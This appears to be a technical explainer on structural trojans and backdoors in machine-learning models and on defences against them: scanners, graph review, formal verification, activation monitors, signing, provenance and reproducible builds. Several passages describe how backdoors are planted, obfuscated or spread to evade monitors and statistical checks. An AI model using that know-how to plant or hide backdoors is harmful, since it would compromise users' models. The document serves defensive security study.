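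General code scanners found more, but not the kind of problem that would reveal a structural trojan. Bandit, a tool that looks for insecure Python code, flagged 7.7% of the Hugging Face repositories with custom code. About 78% of its findings there were `assert` statements, which check a programmer's assumptions and are usually harmless. Such a tool would be unlikely to flag a trojan made of additions and activation functions.

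Libraries mostly leave the decision to the user. Hugging Face's library requires the `trust_remote_code` option, and PyTorch Hub has a similar option, `trust_repo`. Siddiq and colleagues read over 600 developer discussions about these options and found that many users misunderstood them. Some thought `trust_remote_code` only allowed the library to read a model's metadata. Others confused it with revision pinning, which makes the library load one fixed version of a repository.

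Pinning a repository to a reviewed version protects users from later changes to its code. Suppose someone reviews the code on Monday and an attacker takes over the owner's account on Tuesday. A user who loads the latest version on Wednesday may run code that nobody has reviewed. Pinning Monday's version prevents this, but it doesn't remove a trojan that the reviewer missed.

A cautious user can run the uploader's Python code in an isolated environment, export the model to ONNX, check the exported graph against an allowlist, and deploy only that graph. They then no longer need the uploader's code, which removes a lot of risk to the computer, but a trojan that uses standard operators would survive the export.

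### Stricter rules and what they cost

Langford and colleagues propose banning stacks of operations without trained weights, but the ban would need narrow exceptions for harmless stacks such as Mish. If a scanner allowed tanh and exponentials everywhere because Mish uses them, an attacker could use them too. The scanner would have to recognise the complete Mish pattern, including the different ways export tools write it.

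Mish is far from the only exception. In a typical language model, each attention layer computes scores for pairs of words, divides them by a constant, adds a mask, and uses softmax to turn the results into proportions. The last three steps have no trained weights, so a ban that didn't exempt them would reject nearly every modern language model.

The rule also depends on knowing which numbers came from training. That is a reasonable assumption if the user takes only an architecture and trains it from scratch, as in Langford and colleagues' main scenario. If a model comes with its weights, the uploader chose all the numbers in the file, and labeling some of them as trainable doesn't prove that training set them.

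Langford and colleagues also propose banning hypernetworks, which are networks that produce the weights of another network. In a spam filter for many languages, for example, a small network could detect the language of each message and produce a suitable matrix for the filter's MatMul node. They worry that this design lets one part of a model reprogram the rest, which makes a trojan very hard to locate and its effects hard to limit.

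A scanner could look for MatMul nodes in which both inputs depend on the user's data, since in an ordinary layer one of them is a stored matrix. But this check alone would flag almost every language model, because attention layers also multiply two matrices that the model has just computed. The scanner would need to use the surrounding nodes to tell attention from a hypernetwork. The ban might still cause little disruption for an organisation that uses only a few familiar types of model, because a reviewer could approve each type by hand.

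#### Accepting only architectures from a maintained library

A simpler policy is to allow whole architectures. The user downloads only weights and a settings file, and a well-known library builds the graph with its own code. If the weights are in safetensors format, this shuts out both code that runs when the weight file loads and any structure the uploader wrote. The uploader can still choose among the library's settings, such as the number of layers or the activation function, but can't add a new route through the network.

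Judging by Siddiq and colleagues' count, this policy would exclude only a small share of the repositories on Hugging Face. It would mostly inconvenience people who want the newest models, because a new architecture often appears as custom code and they would have to wait until a library supports it. In the discussions Siddiq and colleagues studied, many developers asked library maintainers to add such models officially so that they could stop using `trust_remote_code`.

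The policy also means that the user trusts the library instead of the uploader. If someone put a trojan in the library's code for a popular architecture, it would affect every model built from that code, and the user would see no warning about custom code. A signature on the library would show who released it, but not whether the code was free of trojans.

Attackers and researchers have found ways into widely used libraries before. In late 2022, PyTorch's developers discovered a compromised dependency in the nightly version, and many users had to reinstall it. Langford and colleagues also cite later reports of an attack that let outsiders inject code into PyTorch through GitHub's automated build systems. They don't report a structural trojan in either incident, but someone with that access could have changed a model definition.

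A library's own safeguards can fail too. The `onnx.hub.load` function is supposed to warn users before it loads a model from an unofficial source. NixOS's *ONNX Untrusted Model Repository Warnings Suppressed by silent=True in onnx.hub.load()* reports that callers could suppress these warnings in versions up to 1.20.1.

Even a program with a fixed set of architectures may accept more than numbers from an uploader. llama.cpp, a popular program for running language models, builds their graphs with its own code, but its developers advise users in *SECURITY.md* to run untrusted models in a sandbox. Model files for llama.cpp can include a chat template, a small script that arranges a conversation into text for the model. Promptfoo cites a flaw in llama-cpp-python, a package for using llama.cpp from Python, that let a malicious template run code, and an allowlist of architectures would not have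 prevented this.

Still, a maintained library is usually more trustworthy than an unknown uploader's repository. Many more people read and use its code, and a reviewer who checks its Llama implementation has checked the architecture of thousands of fine-tuned models. The reviewer must recheck the relevant code when the library changes, but that is far less work than reviewing a new model definition with every download.

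## Could deeper analysis or running the model close the gap?

A reviewer who has found a suspicious branch, perhaps with a graph diff, can check whether any permitted input activates it. In the toy spam filter, if a message can contain at most 999 links and 999 exclamation marks, there are a million possible inputs, and a computer can try them all in seconds. If T(x) is 0 for all of them, the branch can never do anything, but if T(x) is 1 only for (1, 2), the reviewer has found the trigger.

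Most models have far too many possible inputs for a reviewer to try them all. A CIFAR-10 picture has only 32 by 32 pixels, but the number of possible pictures has about 7,400 digits. The reviewer needs either a proof that covers all inputs at once or a good way of choosing which inputs to try.

### What a formal verifier can prove

A formal verifier is a program that proves statements about all inputs in a given range. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, presented one for networks that use ReLU. They tested it on 45 small networks from a prototype of ACAS Xu, a system that helps unmanned aircraft avoid collisions. For example, the score for the advice "clear of conflict" should never exceed 1,500 when the other aircraft is distant and much slower. Reluplex searches for an input in that range with a higher score, and either finds one or proves that none exists.

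A question about a trojan can take the same form. The reviewer specifies which inputs are permitted, and the verifier searches for one that makes T(x) greater than 0.5. If it finds one, the reviewer can easily check it by running the model on that input.

Finding such an input can be much harder. Katz and colleagues proved that questions of this kind are NP-complete for ReLU networks. A computer can quickly check a proposed solution to an NP-complete problem, but nobody knows a method that finds solutions quickly in every case, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

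The proof turns a logic puzzle into a network. The puzzle is a list of conditions such as "A or B or not C", and solving it means choosing true or false for each letter so that every condition holds. In the network, a few ReLU nodes represent each condition and give 1 if it holds and 0 if it doesn't, and a final node adds up the results. With 100 conditions, the output can reach 100 only if the puzzle has a solution. A verifier that was fast on every ReLU network could therefore quickly solve every puzzle of this kind, which is a classic NP-complete problem.

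The difficulty comes from the two cases of ReLU, which either passes a number on or replaces it with 0. Each ACAS Xu network has 300 ReLU nodes, so a verifier that tried every combination of cases would have to check 2³⁰⁰, a number with 91 digits. Reluplex delays choosing a case as long as possible, and Katz and colleagues found that it could often ignore many of the nodes. Earlier specialised tools could handle only very small networks, for example with one hidden layer of 10 to 20 nodes. The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) warns that Reluplex can still take exponentially long in the worst case, but calls its results on larger networks promising.

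Researchers have since verified larger image classifiers, and *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) presents a Reluplex-based framework for convolutional networks, which are often used for images. Proofs about image classifiers usually cover a narrow range of inputs, such as all tiny changes to one picture. Nobody seems to have proved a comparable property for every possible prompt to a language model with billions of weights.

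### A hard problem can have easy cases

NP-completeness describes the worst case, so some networks can still be easy to check, and a suspicious branch may be one of them. If the trigger detector has ten nodes and reads the raw input, a verifier can check whether T(x) can ever be 1 without analyzing the rest of the model. The model's billions of weights matter only for working out how the branch changes the answer once it is active. Reluplex handles only ReLU and linear operations, so a branch with other activation functions would need a different tool.

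This approach requires the reviewer to know which branch to check. Otherwise, they would have to specify the correct output for every input and have the verifier search for an exception. The designers of a collision-avoidance system can write some firm rules, but nobody can write a complete rule for what counts as spam.

Finding an input that activates the branch doesn't prove it is a trojan either, since the legitimate rule for messages without links is also active for a thousand of the million possible inputs.

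An attacker can also deliberately choose a branch that is hard to analyse. Theoretical work on undetectable backdoors shows that, in some cases, detection can be computationally infeasible.

### One function, many graphs

Obfuscation means rewriting a program so that it does the same thing but is harder to understand. It works on computation graphs because the same function can be written in endless ways. The spam filter adds the number of links to the number of exclamation marks, but another graph could get the same result by doubling both numbers, adding them and halving the sum. A program could make thousands of such changes, and the new graph would look nothing like the old one.

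Langford and colleagues cite legitimate tools that obfuscate a model's graph to help companies stop competitors from copying its architecture. An obfuscated graph is therefore not proof of a trojan, although a user could reasonably refuse a model whose graph nobody can read.

A trojan's logic can also be spread over the graph. In the interleaved designs that Langford and colleagues describe, several small detectors at different points replace a single detector, and each may look like an ordinary gate. The researchers consider these designs difficult to build and potentially very difficult to detect. In their tests, interleaved trojans slowed the model by a modest 6.2% to 8.0%, compared with 4.3% to 6.0% for trojans with a separate path.

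Rewriting a graph can defeat a rule that matches a particular shape, and it makes the graph much slower to read. The correct verification result stays the same, because it depends only on what the graph computes, but extra nodes can make it take longer to find. Checking an obfuscated graph against a clean one is hard for the same reason, since it means determining whether any input makes their outputs differ. For ReLU networks, that is the same kind of NP-complete problem.

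### What the proofs of undetectability cover

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that pays an outside company to train a model for loan decisions. The company adds a backdoor and secretly sells applicants instructions for changing a few details of their application, such as the last digits of the loan amount, so that the model approves it.

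The researchers call a backdoor undetectable if no efficient program can tell the altered model from a clean one. The meaning of this definition depends on the program's access to the model. With black-box access, the program can only submit inputs and read the outputs, while white-box access gives it the complete model, including the weights. Their paper has results for both settings, and *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) adds another result.

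| Result | What the detector sees | Which models | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature backdoor (2022) | Inputs and outputs | Any classifier | One-way functions exist |
| Random-feature backdoor (2022) | The complete model and its training data | Networks with one hidden layer of random features | Certain problems about lattices or hidden patterns in random data are hard |
| Obfuscated-model backdoor (2024) | The complete model | Models that their maker trained and then obfuscated | One-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist |

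A one-way function is easy to compute but hard to reverse. Most modern cryptography depends on such functions, so the assumption in the first row is mild.

The signature backdoor uses a digital signature, which someone creates with a secret key and anyone can check with a public key. The attacker adds a component that checks whether part of the input is a valid signature for the rest. If it is, the component overrides the model's answer. Nobody without the secret key can produce a valid signature in any reasonable time, so only someone who has the key can find an input on which the altered model's answer differs from the original's.

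This is a structural trojan, since the signature check runs alongside the original classifier. The researchers don't try to hide the check from someone who reads the model, and a reviewer who diffed the graph or read it patiently might well notice it. But even with the whole graph, the reviewer couldn't find an input that activates the branch. A verifier would probably run out of time, and its failure to find a trigger wouldn't be evidence that none exists. The reviewer could still reject the model, because a loan classifier has no obvious need to check signatures.

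To plant the random-feature backdoor, the attacker runs the normal training algorithm on the normal data and tampers only with the random numbers it uses. The altered network has the same graph as a clean one, and under the assumptions in the table, no efficient program can distinguish their weights. Because the backdoor is in the weights, even perfect inspection of the graph would miss it. Unlike with the signature backdoor, anyone who sees one altered input next to its original can work out the key and use it on other inputs. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues describe the construction as a proof of concept. They leave open whether the backdoor could survive if developers train all of the network's weights after the random start, as they usually do.

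The 2024 paper shows that a backdoor can be undetectable to someone with the complete model and still be unusable by anyone without the key, if the model's maker obfuscates the model after training. The method relies on indistinguishability obfuscation, a very strong theoretical form of obfuscation. If two programs of similar size do the same thing, nobody can efficiently tell which of them an obfuscated version came from. The paper compares the backdoored model with an honest model that has also been obfuscated, so the result doesn't apply to someone who insists on a plain, readable graph.

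Under standard cryptographic assumptions, the theorems of Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues support the claim that no efficient method can detect every backdoor in a classifier. Their stated conclusion, that "detecting backdoors in classifiers is impossible", is broader. The theorems don't show that the trojan in a particular file is undetectable, or that an attacker can add a trojan to the readable graph of an ordinary trained model without leaving visible traces.

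Retraining may not help with the backdoors they do cover. The 2022 paper proves that anyone can rewrite a neural network, with one extra layer and a similar size, so that it gives the same answers but gradient descent, the usual training method, doesn't change it. Fine-tuning such a model wouldn't disrupt a backdoor. The user would probably notice that fine-tuning had no effect, because the model wouldn't improve at their own task either.

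### Removing a backdoor without finding it

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024), which shares two authors with the 2022 paper, argues that a user can sometimes remove a backdoor without detecting it. It compares this to washing one's hands, which removes germs that nobody can see.

Their idea comes from work in the 1980s on programs that correct their own errors. Suppose the toy spam filter reports its spam score, and a trojan lowers the score only for the message (1, 2). To find the correct score without submitting that message, the user picks a random message, say (4, 3), and adds it to the first to get (5, 5). The filter gives (5, 5) a score of 10 and (4, 3) a score of 7. Neither message triggers the trojan, so the difference, 3, is the correct score for (1, 2).

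The filter could also be wrong about one of the random messages, so the user repeats the process with others and takes the most common result. In the paper's example, a program for addition and subtraction gives wrong answers to a random 15% of questions. Each attempt to correct it uses three random questions, so the chance that any of the three answers is wrong is at most 45%. Each attempt is therefore right at least 55% of the time, and the most common result of many attempts is almost certainly right.

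This works because the correct spam score follows a simple formula. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues prove that versions of the method work when the correct answers are close to a linear or polynomial function, or to one of a class of functions that includes shallow decision trees. These versions use only the model's inputs and outputs, so obfuscation doesn't affect them. But nobody knows such a formula for whether a photo shows a cat, let alone for a good answer to a question. The researchers call their results preliminary evidence that such techniques could one day work on real models.

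The 2022 paper had proposed a different defence, randomised smoothing, in which the user adds random noise to the input several times and averages the model's answers. If a trigger changes the input much less than the noise does, the averaged answers with and without it will be nearly the same. But an attacker who knows the noise level can use a trigger that makes a bigger change, and adding more noise makes the model less accurate. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues add that an attacker targeting one particular input can corrupt the answers to everything near it, which would make the average stable but wrong.

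They also describe work by Christiano, Hilton, Lecomte and Xu (2024), who studied a defender with access to the complete model. The results were also mixed, with a defence possible in some cases and impossible in others.

### Following the data the attacker can understand

Langford and colleagues recommend a more practical shortcut, in which reviewers follow the raw input, the final output and the output of any frozen part through the graph. Reviewers only have to notice an unexpected route from one of these places and don't need to recognise a trigger detector.

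The shortcut is less reliable when the attacker knows the weights, as in Langford and colleagues' licence-plate reader example, where the attacker uploads a trained model. That attacker could put a detector at almost any layer. Retraining from scratch would change the detector's inputs and probably disable it, and heavy fine-tuning might do the same. A user who runs the model unchanged would have to examine much more of the graph.

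Frozen weights cause a similar problem. Developers often take a pretrained image network, keep its weights fixed, and train only a few layers on top. If those weights are public, the attacker knows what the pretrained network's output means. The defender then has to trace that output as well as the raw image.

Briglia and colleagues had complete trained models, so they could have placed their detector deep inside the network. They used the weights to calculate s from the model's responses to a small set of examples, but their detector still reads the incoming text directly. A language model receives text as a list of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, each identified by a number. An ordinary vision-language model uses these numbers for only a few things, such as looking up each token's stored values and marking where the image belongs. Someone who traces the numbers should therefore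 notice a route that takes them to a layer in the middle of the network. Only one of the 14 participants in the researchers' study found a trojan, but nobody had told them to trace the tokens, so the study doesn't show how well tracing works.

Tracing also finds harmless routes, such as masks that hide empty positions. Like a graph diff, it gives the reviewer a short list of things to explain, but it doesn't need a reference graph.

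### Putting trainable layers around the model

Langford and colleagues also tested a defence called a weight sandbox, which doesn't require anyone to find the trojan. The user adds a small trainable layer before the model and another after it, then trains them. The first layer changes the input before the detector sees it, so the attacker's trigger may no longer match.

Suppose the trojan in the spam filter activates only when the counts are exactly (1, 2). If the added layer multiplies every count by 1.1, the detector receives (1.1, 2.2) and stays inactive. The trojan is still there, and some other message might now activate it, but the attacker doesn't know which.

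The paper first says that the sandbox "effectively disrupts" the trojans while preserving accuracy, but later describes a small loss of performance and a "major improvement in partially disabling" them. The later, more cautious account seems safer to rely on, since even the earlier passage introduces the sandbox by saying only that trojans "have a chance to be disabled".

Results may also be weaker in some situations. If the model already works well, training may leave the first layer passing the input through almost unchanged, and a detector that tolerates small differences might still recognise the trigger. The layer also has to come before everything that reads the input. This is simple for images, where a layer can adjust the colours slightly, but much harder for text, because a token's number is only a label. Changing token 500 to token 550 would replace the word with an unrelated one.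 A sandbox placed after the model has looked up the tokens' stored values would come too late to disrupt Briglia and colleagues' trojan, which reads the token numbers.

### Why random tests miss the trigger

Running the model on many inputs is easier than any of these methods, but random tests are very unlikely to contain the trigger. Suppose a model knows 50,000 tokens and the trigger is a particular sequence of three tokens at the start of a prompt. The chance that a random prompt begins with it is

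(1 / 50,000)³ = 8 × 10⁻¹⁵

The chance that a million random prompts would hit the sequence at least once is about 8 in a billion. If the sequence could appear anywhere in a 1,000-token prompt, it would have 998 possible positions, and the chance would rise to about 8 in a million.

Realistic prompts aren't much better for this purpose, because an attacker can choose a phrase that people never write.

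A tester usually can't search for the trigger step by step either. Such a search needs some sign that it is getting closer, and an exact detector outputs 0 whether two of the three tokens are correct or none are.

Testing becomes much more useful when the tester knows something about the detector. If the trigger is a single token that can appear anywhere, as in most of Briglia and colleagues' experiments, 50 prompts of 1,000 different tokens each would cover a 50,000-token vocabulary. The tester would still need to notice the changed behaviour, which may be difficult with such odd prompts. If a reviewer has already isolated the detector, they can run it without the rest of the model. A trigger made of three tokens at the start of a prompt has 125 trillion possible combinations. At an assumed ten billion a second, which may be realistic for a detector with only a few operations, trying them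 all would take about three and a half hours. Trying every input wouldn't work against a signature check, which has far too many.

#### Small signs on ordinary inputs

A badly made trojan may slightly affect a model's results on ordinary inputs. Langford and colleagues took a ResNet18 image classifier that scored 92.96% on CIFAR-10 and added detectors that were slightly active even without the trigger. For one type of trojan, an average activity of 0.1 reduced accuracy to 90.76%. For another type, the same activity had no effect on accuracy. An exact detector did not affect accuracy for either type.

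Training can reveal an inexact detector too, because the detector's activity changes the weight updates. If a user trained a clean copy from the same random initial weights, its final weights would differ from the trojaned model's. But a user who already has a clean copy could compare the two graphs instead.

Speed is another possible clue. In Langford and colleagues' tests, all twelve types of trojan slowed the model, by at least 3.5% and by a median of 5.4%. One type made it more than 100 times slower, which any user would notice. The typical slowdown is harder to interpret, because a different software version or a less efficient but trojan-free implementation could easily slow the model as much.

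### Watching the model's internal numbers

A user can watch for the trigger's effects while the model is in use, instead of looking for the trigger before deployment. ModelShield monitors what a model does to the computer, but a structural trojan can work without affecting that. Briglia and colleagues' monitor checks the numbers inside the model.

It relies on the fact that neighbouring layers in these models usually hold similar numbers, because each layer makes only a limited change. The monitor measures this with cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. In the spam filter, the trojan changes the scores from (3, 1) to (3, 6). The cosine similarity between the two is

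(3 × 3 + 1 × 6) / (√10 × √45) ≈ 0.71

If the step normally left the scores almost unchanged, with a similarity near 1, a drop to 0.71 would be conspicuous.

For each input, the monitor records the similarity between each layer and the next, which gives 12 numbers for BLIP. For Qwen3-VL, it compares the layers in three ways at 36 steps, which gives 108. The researchers trained an Isolation Forest, a standard method for finding unusual data points, on clean inputs only. They used other clean inputs to set the alert threshold. The defender therefore doesn't need examples of the trigger.

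| Model and attack | Triggered inputs detected | Clean inputs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| BLIP, biased image search | 1,386 of 1,500 (92.4%) | 9.93% |
| Qwen3-VL, refusal to answer | 500 of 500 (100%) | 2.6% |

Briglia and colleagues calibrated the monitor against trojans that act at a single layer. They warn that an attacker could evade it by spreading smaller changes over several layers or by preserving the similarity between them.

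The false alarms would also be a burden. Suppose a service receives 100,000 prompts a day and ten of them contain the trigger. At the Qwen3-VL rates, the monitor would flag all ten and about 2,600 clean prompts. At the BLIP rates, it would flag nine of the ten and about 9,900 clean prompts. The researchers calibrated the monitor on clean data chosen to suit each task, so the rates could be worse for a general chatbot, which receives a much wider variety of requests.

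The monitor can help sort these alerts, because the researchers also tested a way to find the part of the input that caused each one. For Qwen3-VL, this method picked out the trigger word in 499 of 500 cases, and removing that word cancelled the alert in 491. For BLIP, it found the right word in 1,410 of 1,500 cases, and removing or correcting the word cancelled 1,318 alerts. If the same odd word kept causing alerts, a reviewer could put it into harmless prompts and see whether the answers changed the same way each time. That could reveal the trigger without a search, but only after someone had used it.

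## What do signatures, provenance records and reproducible builds add?

Signatures, provenance records and reproducible builds help a user find out where a model came from without searching it for a trojan. If the user can show that a graph was built from reviewed source code and never altered, nobody can have added a trojan along the way.

Suppose a company releases the toy spam filter as an ONNX file. A user might want to know four things about it, and each needs its own kind of evidence.

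| Claim | Evidence | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The file hasn't changed | Hash | Who made the file, and whether it was ever safe |
| A named party released it | Signature | How they made it |
| It came from stated inputs by a stated process | Provenance attestation | Whether the inputs were safe |
| Other people can repeat the process and get the same file | Reproducible build | Whether the inputs and tools were safe |

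### Hashes and signatures

Many software projects record the hash of every package they download, and reject a later download if its hash differs. Nesbitt (2026) points out in *Signing is for the bad days* that a matching hash shows the file hasn't changed since someone recorded the hash, but not that it was the right file to begin with. If the spam filter already contained a trojan when the project recorded its hash, the trojaned file would pass every later check.

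A signature adds the identity of the signer, since only the holder of the secret key can produce it. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, has a signature format for models. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) explains that the signing program hashes every file in the release, lists the hashes in a manifest, and signs the manifest. One signature can therefore cover the weights, settings and model code. If even one byte of a file changes, its hash no longer matches the manifest and the check fails.

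*Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes how publishers commonly sign only the weights or the packaged program, while people go on editing templates and metadata that the signature doesn't cover. It presents an attack that exploits this gap and that would fail if the publisher signed the whole release and the user's software checked the signature. An attacker could use the same gap to plant a structural trojan by adding T(x)s to an unsigned Python file, and the signature on the weights would still be valid.

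The user also has to know whose signature to expect. Sigstore, an open-source signing system, lets people sign with an existing online account, so they don't have to look after a long-term key. *Sentry* (2025), a paper on authenticating models and datasets, describes how Sigstore combines this login with a public log of identities and signatures. A company can watch the log for signatures others have made in its name. IBM's instructions for checking its Granite language models include the exact email address the signature should belong to. Without that address the check would be worthless, because an attacker can sign a trojaned copy with their own account and the signature will be valid.

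Kalu and Davis (2025) argue in *Why Software Signing (Still) Matters* that even a well-protected hub doesn't make signatures unnecessary, because its guarantees don't automatically carry over when software passes from one distributor to another. A name on a hub can also get a new owner. Langford and colleagues cite "AIJacking" attacks on Hugging Face, in which attackers re-registered names that other people's models had used. A program that loaded such a model by name would have received whatever the new owner uploaded, but that upload would have failed a check against the original owner's signature.

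Model code has a similar problem, because git, the version-control system that hubs use, lets anyone enter any name as the author of a change. Hugging Face's *Signing commits with GPG* explains how developers can sign their changes with GPG, an encryption tool, to prove who made them.

### Who signs and who checks

*Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) announced the first full version of OpenSSF's signing software in April 2025. NVIDIA now signs every model version in NGC, its model catalogue, and IBM has signed Granite models through Sigstore. HiddenLayer, a security company that helped write the signing format, lists Google's Kaggle among the hubs adopting it. Google (2025) planned to build signing into the upload process of model hubs and into machine-learning frameworks, so that developers could sign models without changing their training code.

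Signature checking is further behind. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) reports that operators still have to enforce signature checks by hand when a server downloads a model. Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025) was still the latest release in May 2026, and its developers classed it as alpha software. The abstract for an OpenSSF (2026) conference talk scheduled for 6 October 2026 describes AI models as still outside the established provenance frameworks, and lists unsigned models and unverifiable training environments among the gaps.

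Hugging Face's *Publish models from CI without HF_TOKEN* (2026) announced in June that automated build systems can now publish models by proving their identity, without a stored access token. That leaves attackers one less token to steal. It authenticates the upload but doesn't record how the file was built.

### What a provenance attestation records

For the spam filter, a provenance attestation might list the file's hash, the commit in the company's repository that the file came from, and the automated workflow that exported it. A commit is a saved version of the code with its own identifier. The builder, or the platform that ran the build, signs the attestation.

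How much this is worth depends on how easily someone could forge it. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), a framework for software security, grades builds on this basis. SLSA's *Build* defines three levels above zero:

- At level 1, a record exists, but it may be unsigned and is trivial to forge. It mainly helps developers notice mistakes, such as exporting the model from the wrong commit.
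- At level 2, a hosted platform runs the build and signs the record itself. Anyone who alters the file afterwards can't produce a matching record without a deliberate attack on the system, though that attack may be easy.
- At level 3, the platform also prevents builds from influencing one another and keeps the signing key away from the steps that the developer controls. Forging a record then requires a flaw in the platform that most attackers couldn't exploit.

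If the company exports its spam filter on a level 3 platform, an attacker with a stolen hub password can still upload a trojaned ONNX file. But the attacker can't easily get a provenance record that ties the file to the company's repository, so a user who requires that record will reject the file.

Nesbitt (2026), in *Signing and Attestations Across Package Registries*, describes a December 2024 attack on the Python package of Ultralytics, the developer of the YOLOv5 object detector. The first malicious releases came out of the project's own release workflow and carried valid attestations, which correctly recorded that the workflow had produced those files. The attackers uploaded a later batch with a leaked token, and those releases had no attestations. Investigators used this difference to separate the two batches. A user who refused every release without an attestation would have avoided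 only the later batch.

The attestation also doesn't show that the commit it names is safe. SLSA version 1.2 added a separate track for source code, which covers the history of changes and the controls on them. Good controls make it harder to change the code without other developers noticing, but somebody still has to recognise T(x)s as a trojan.

#### Records of training

Google (2023) argued that developers can treat training as a build that turns data and code into a model, much as a compiler turns code into a program. *SLSA for Models*, a proof of concept from the Sigstore project, generates provenance records for models trained on GitHub's or Google's platforms. If someone later finds a flaw in a training framework, users can check these records to see which models to retrain. The records could also help them find models produced by an export tool that was adding trojans.

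Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos (2026) propose that a training record should include the training scripts and their commits, library versions, random seeds, the type of processor and its drivers, and hashes of the files that training produced. The Coalition for Secure AI (2026) recommends that developers publish signed claims of this kind because users can rarely inspect the training themselves.

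A signed claim can be false. If a company signs a statement that it trained the spam filter on clean data, the signature proves only that the company made the statement. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) notes that current methods have no efficient way to cryptographically bind a record of the training data to the resulting model.

#### Bills of materials

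A model's bill of materials lists its components, training datasets, base models and software dependencies, according to ralphbean's proposal to the Sigstore project, *OMS model signature and other attestations*. The proposal treats this list as separate from the signature on the files and the record of the build, although all three could use the same signed format.

CycloneDX and SPDX are two common formats for these lists. In a draft internet standard for attesting AI models, Sharif criticises both for documenting a model's lineage without cryptographic verification. Even a signed list would contain little information about the model's structure. It might include the version of the export tool, which would be useful if that version later proved to be compromised, but it wouldn't list the graph's nodes. Someone who added a trojan on purpose would be very unlikely to declare it.

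### Why the graph is easier to reproduce than the weights

A reproducible build lets anyone repeat the build process and compare the results, so users don't have to trust the producer's statement. This works well for ordinary software. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) cites continuous tests of Debian, a Linux distribution, in which more than 96% of one release's packages came out identical even when the testers deliberately varied the build environment.

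Exporting a graph is close to this kind of build. The export tool reads or runs the model code and records the operations, so it needs no training data and usually takes seconds or minutes on an ordinary computer. Two people who use the same commit, tool, library versions and settings should get the same nodes and connections after normalising both graphs.

Training is harder to repeat, partly because of rounding. A computer that keeps only three significant digits can get two different answers when it adds 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, and adding the other 4 gives 1,000 again. If it starts with 4 + 4, it gets 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010. Real computers keep more digits, but the order of addition can still change the result.

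Training a large model involves an enormous number of such sums, which the software divides among many processors. The order of addition can depend on the type and number of processors, and sometimes on which one finishes first. Each step starts from the previous step's weights, so a difference in the last digit can grow. Frameworks such as PyTorch have deterministic modes that remove some of this variation. These modes often slow training, and they don't guarantee the same result on different hardware or with another version of the software.

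Training can be repeated exactly under good conditions. Langford and colleagues trained small models with and without a trojan from the same starting point and got bit-identical weights. To repeat the training of a large model, the verifier would need the original data and a similar set of machines, and would have to pay for the entire training run again.

#### Three steps that should have been repeatable

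Liu and Tsai tested much less compute-intensive steps, which turn a published model into the small file people run on their own computers. They studied GGUF, the file format that llama.cpp uses. Because llama.cpp builds the graph with its own code, their results concern the numbers in the file rather than the graph, but they show how much a small omission in the records can matter.

The first conversion, from the developer's checkpoint to a full-precision GGUF file, was exactly reproducible for the one repository tested. A newer version of the conversion tool produced the same weights but different metadata, so comparing whole-file hashes would have raised a false alarm.

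Next comes quantization, which stores the weights with fewer digits. The researchers tried to repeat it for eight files from four repositories, using only the information the publisher had provided, and got one exact match. The model cards didn't give the precision chosen for each tensor or say whether the compiler had merged multiplication and addition into a single operation, which rounds once instead of twice. With both details, seven of the eight files matched on standard PC processors. Turning the merging off changed a measure of the model's prediction quality by 0.06%, too little to distinguish from no change, so exact repetition involved practically no loss of quality here.

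The remaining step was calibration, which runs the model on some text to measure which weights matter most for quantization. Liu and Tsai used the same text and software release as the publisher, but none of the 186 sets of values matched the publisher's. The values typically differed by only about 1 part in 18,000, yet using the recalculated ones changed 141 of the 335 tensors in the quantized file. Calibration runs the model without training it, so a full training run is unlikely to be easier to repeat on someone else's machines.

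They also examined 198 of the 200 most downloaded GGUF repositories, and none recorded the build environment. For up to 148 of them, the original weights and any calibration data were available, so the missing record was the only obstacle to reproducing the build.

#### Why "almost identical" isn't good enough

If honest rebuilds differ slightly, a verifier has to tolerate small differences, and an attacker can hide edits among them. Liu and Tsai estimated that up to about two million small, randomly placed edits could pass as normal variation in a model with 1.1 billion quantized weights.

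A targeted attack needed far fewer changes. The researchers slightly altered the stored values of a single token, which made the model complete "the opposite of hot is" with "hot". None of their statistical tests detected the changes. Comparing the file's hash with that of an exact rebuild would have, because one altered bit changes the hash. This is a good reason to require an exact match wherever possible, as it normally is for graphs.

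#### Proving a training run without repeating it

Some researchers try to avoid the second training run. *Atlas* (2025) presents a system that uses trusted hardware, processors that can sign a statement about which program ran on which inputs. The system collects these statements in a public log, from training through deployment. Its developers built a prototype and tried it on two example pipelines.

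This costs much less than training a large model twice, and the training data can stay private. But users have to trust the hardware's manufacturer, and the developer has to run the whole pipeline on suitable machines. The record would also be just as valid for a model whose code contained a trojan from the start.

### Rebuilding a model from reviewed code

A user can take advantage of the difference between graphs and weights by rebuilding the graph and accepting only the weights from someone else. Suppose a third party has fine-tuned the spam filter and offers the result as an ONNX file, with a separate safetensors copy of the weights. The original model code is public, and a reviewer has read it. The procedure would be as follows:

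1. Download the reviewed commit by its full identifier, and fix the versions of all the libraries it needs. Use this local copy from now on.
2. Build the model and export its graph in an isolated environment. Have someone else do the same on another machine, and compare the two graphs.
3. Open the third party's safetensors file and compare the names, shapes and types of its tensors with those that the code expects. If there is an extra tensor, stop until someone can explain it.
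4. Load the tensors into the rebuilt model, and compare its outputs with those of the third party's ONNX file on a set of test inputs.
5. Deploy the rebuilt model, and sign it or record its hash.

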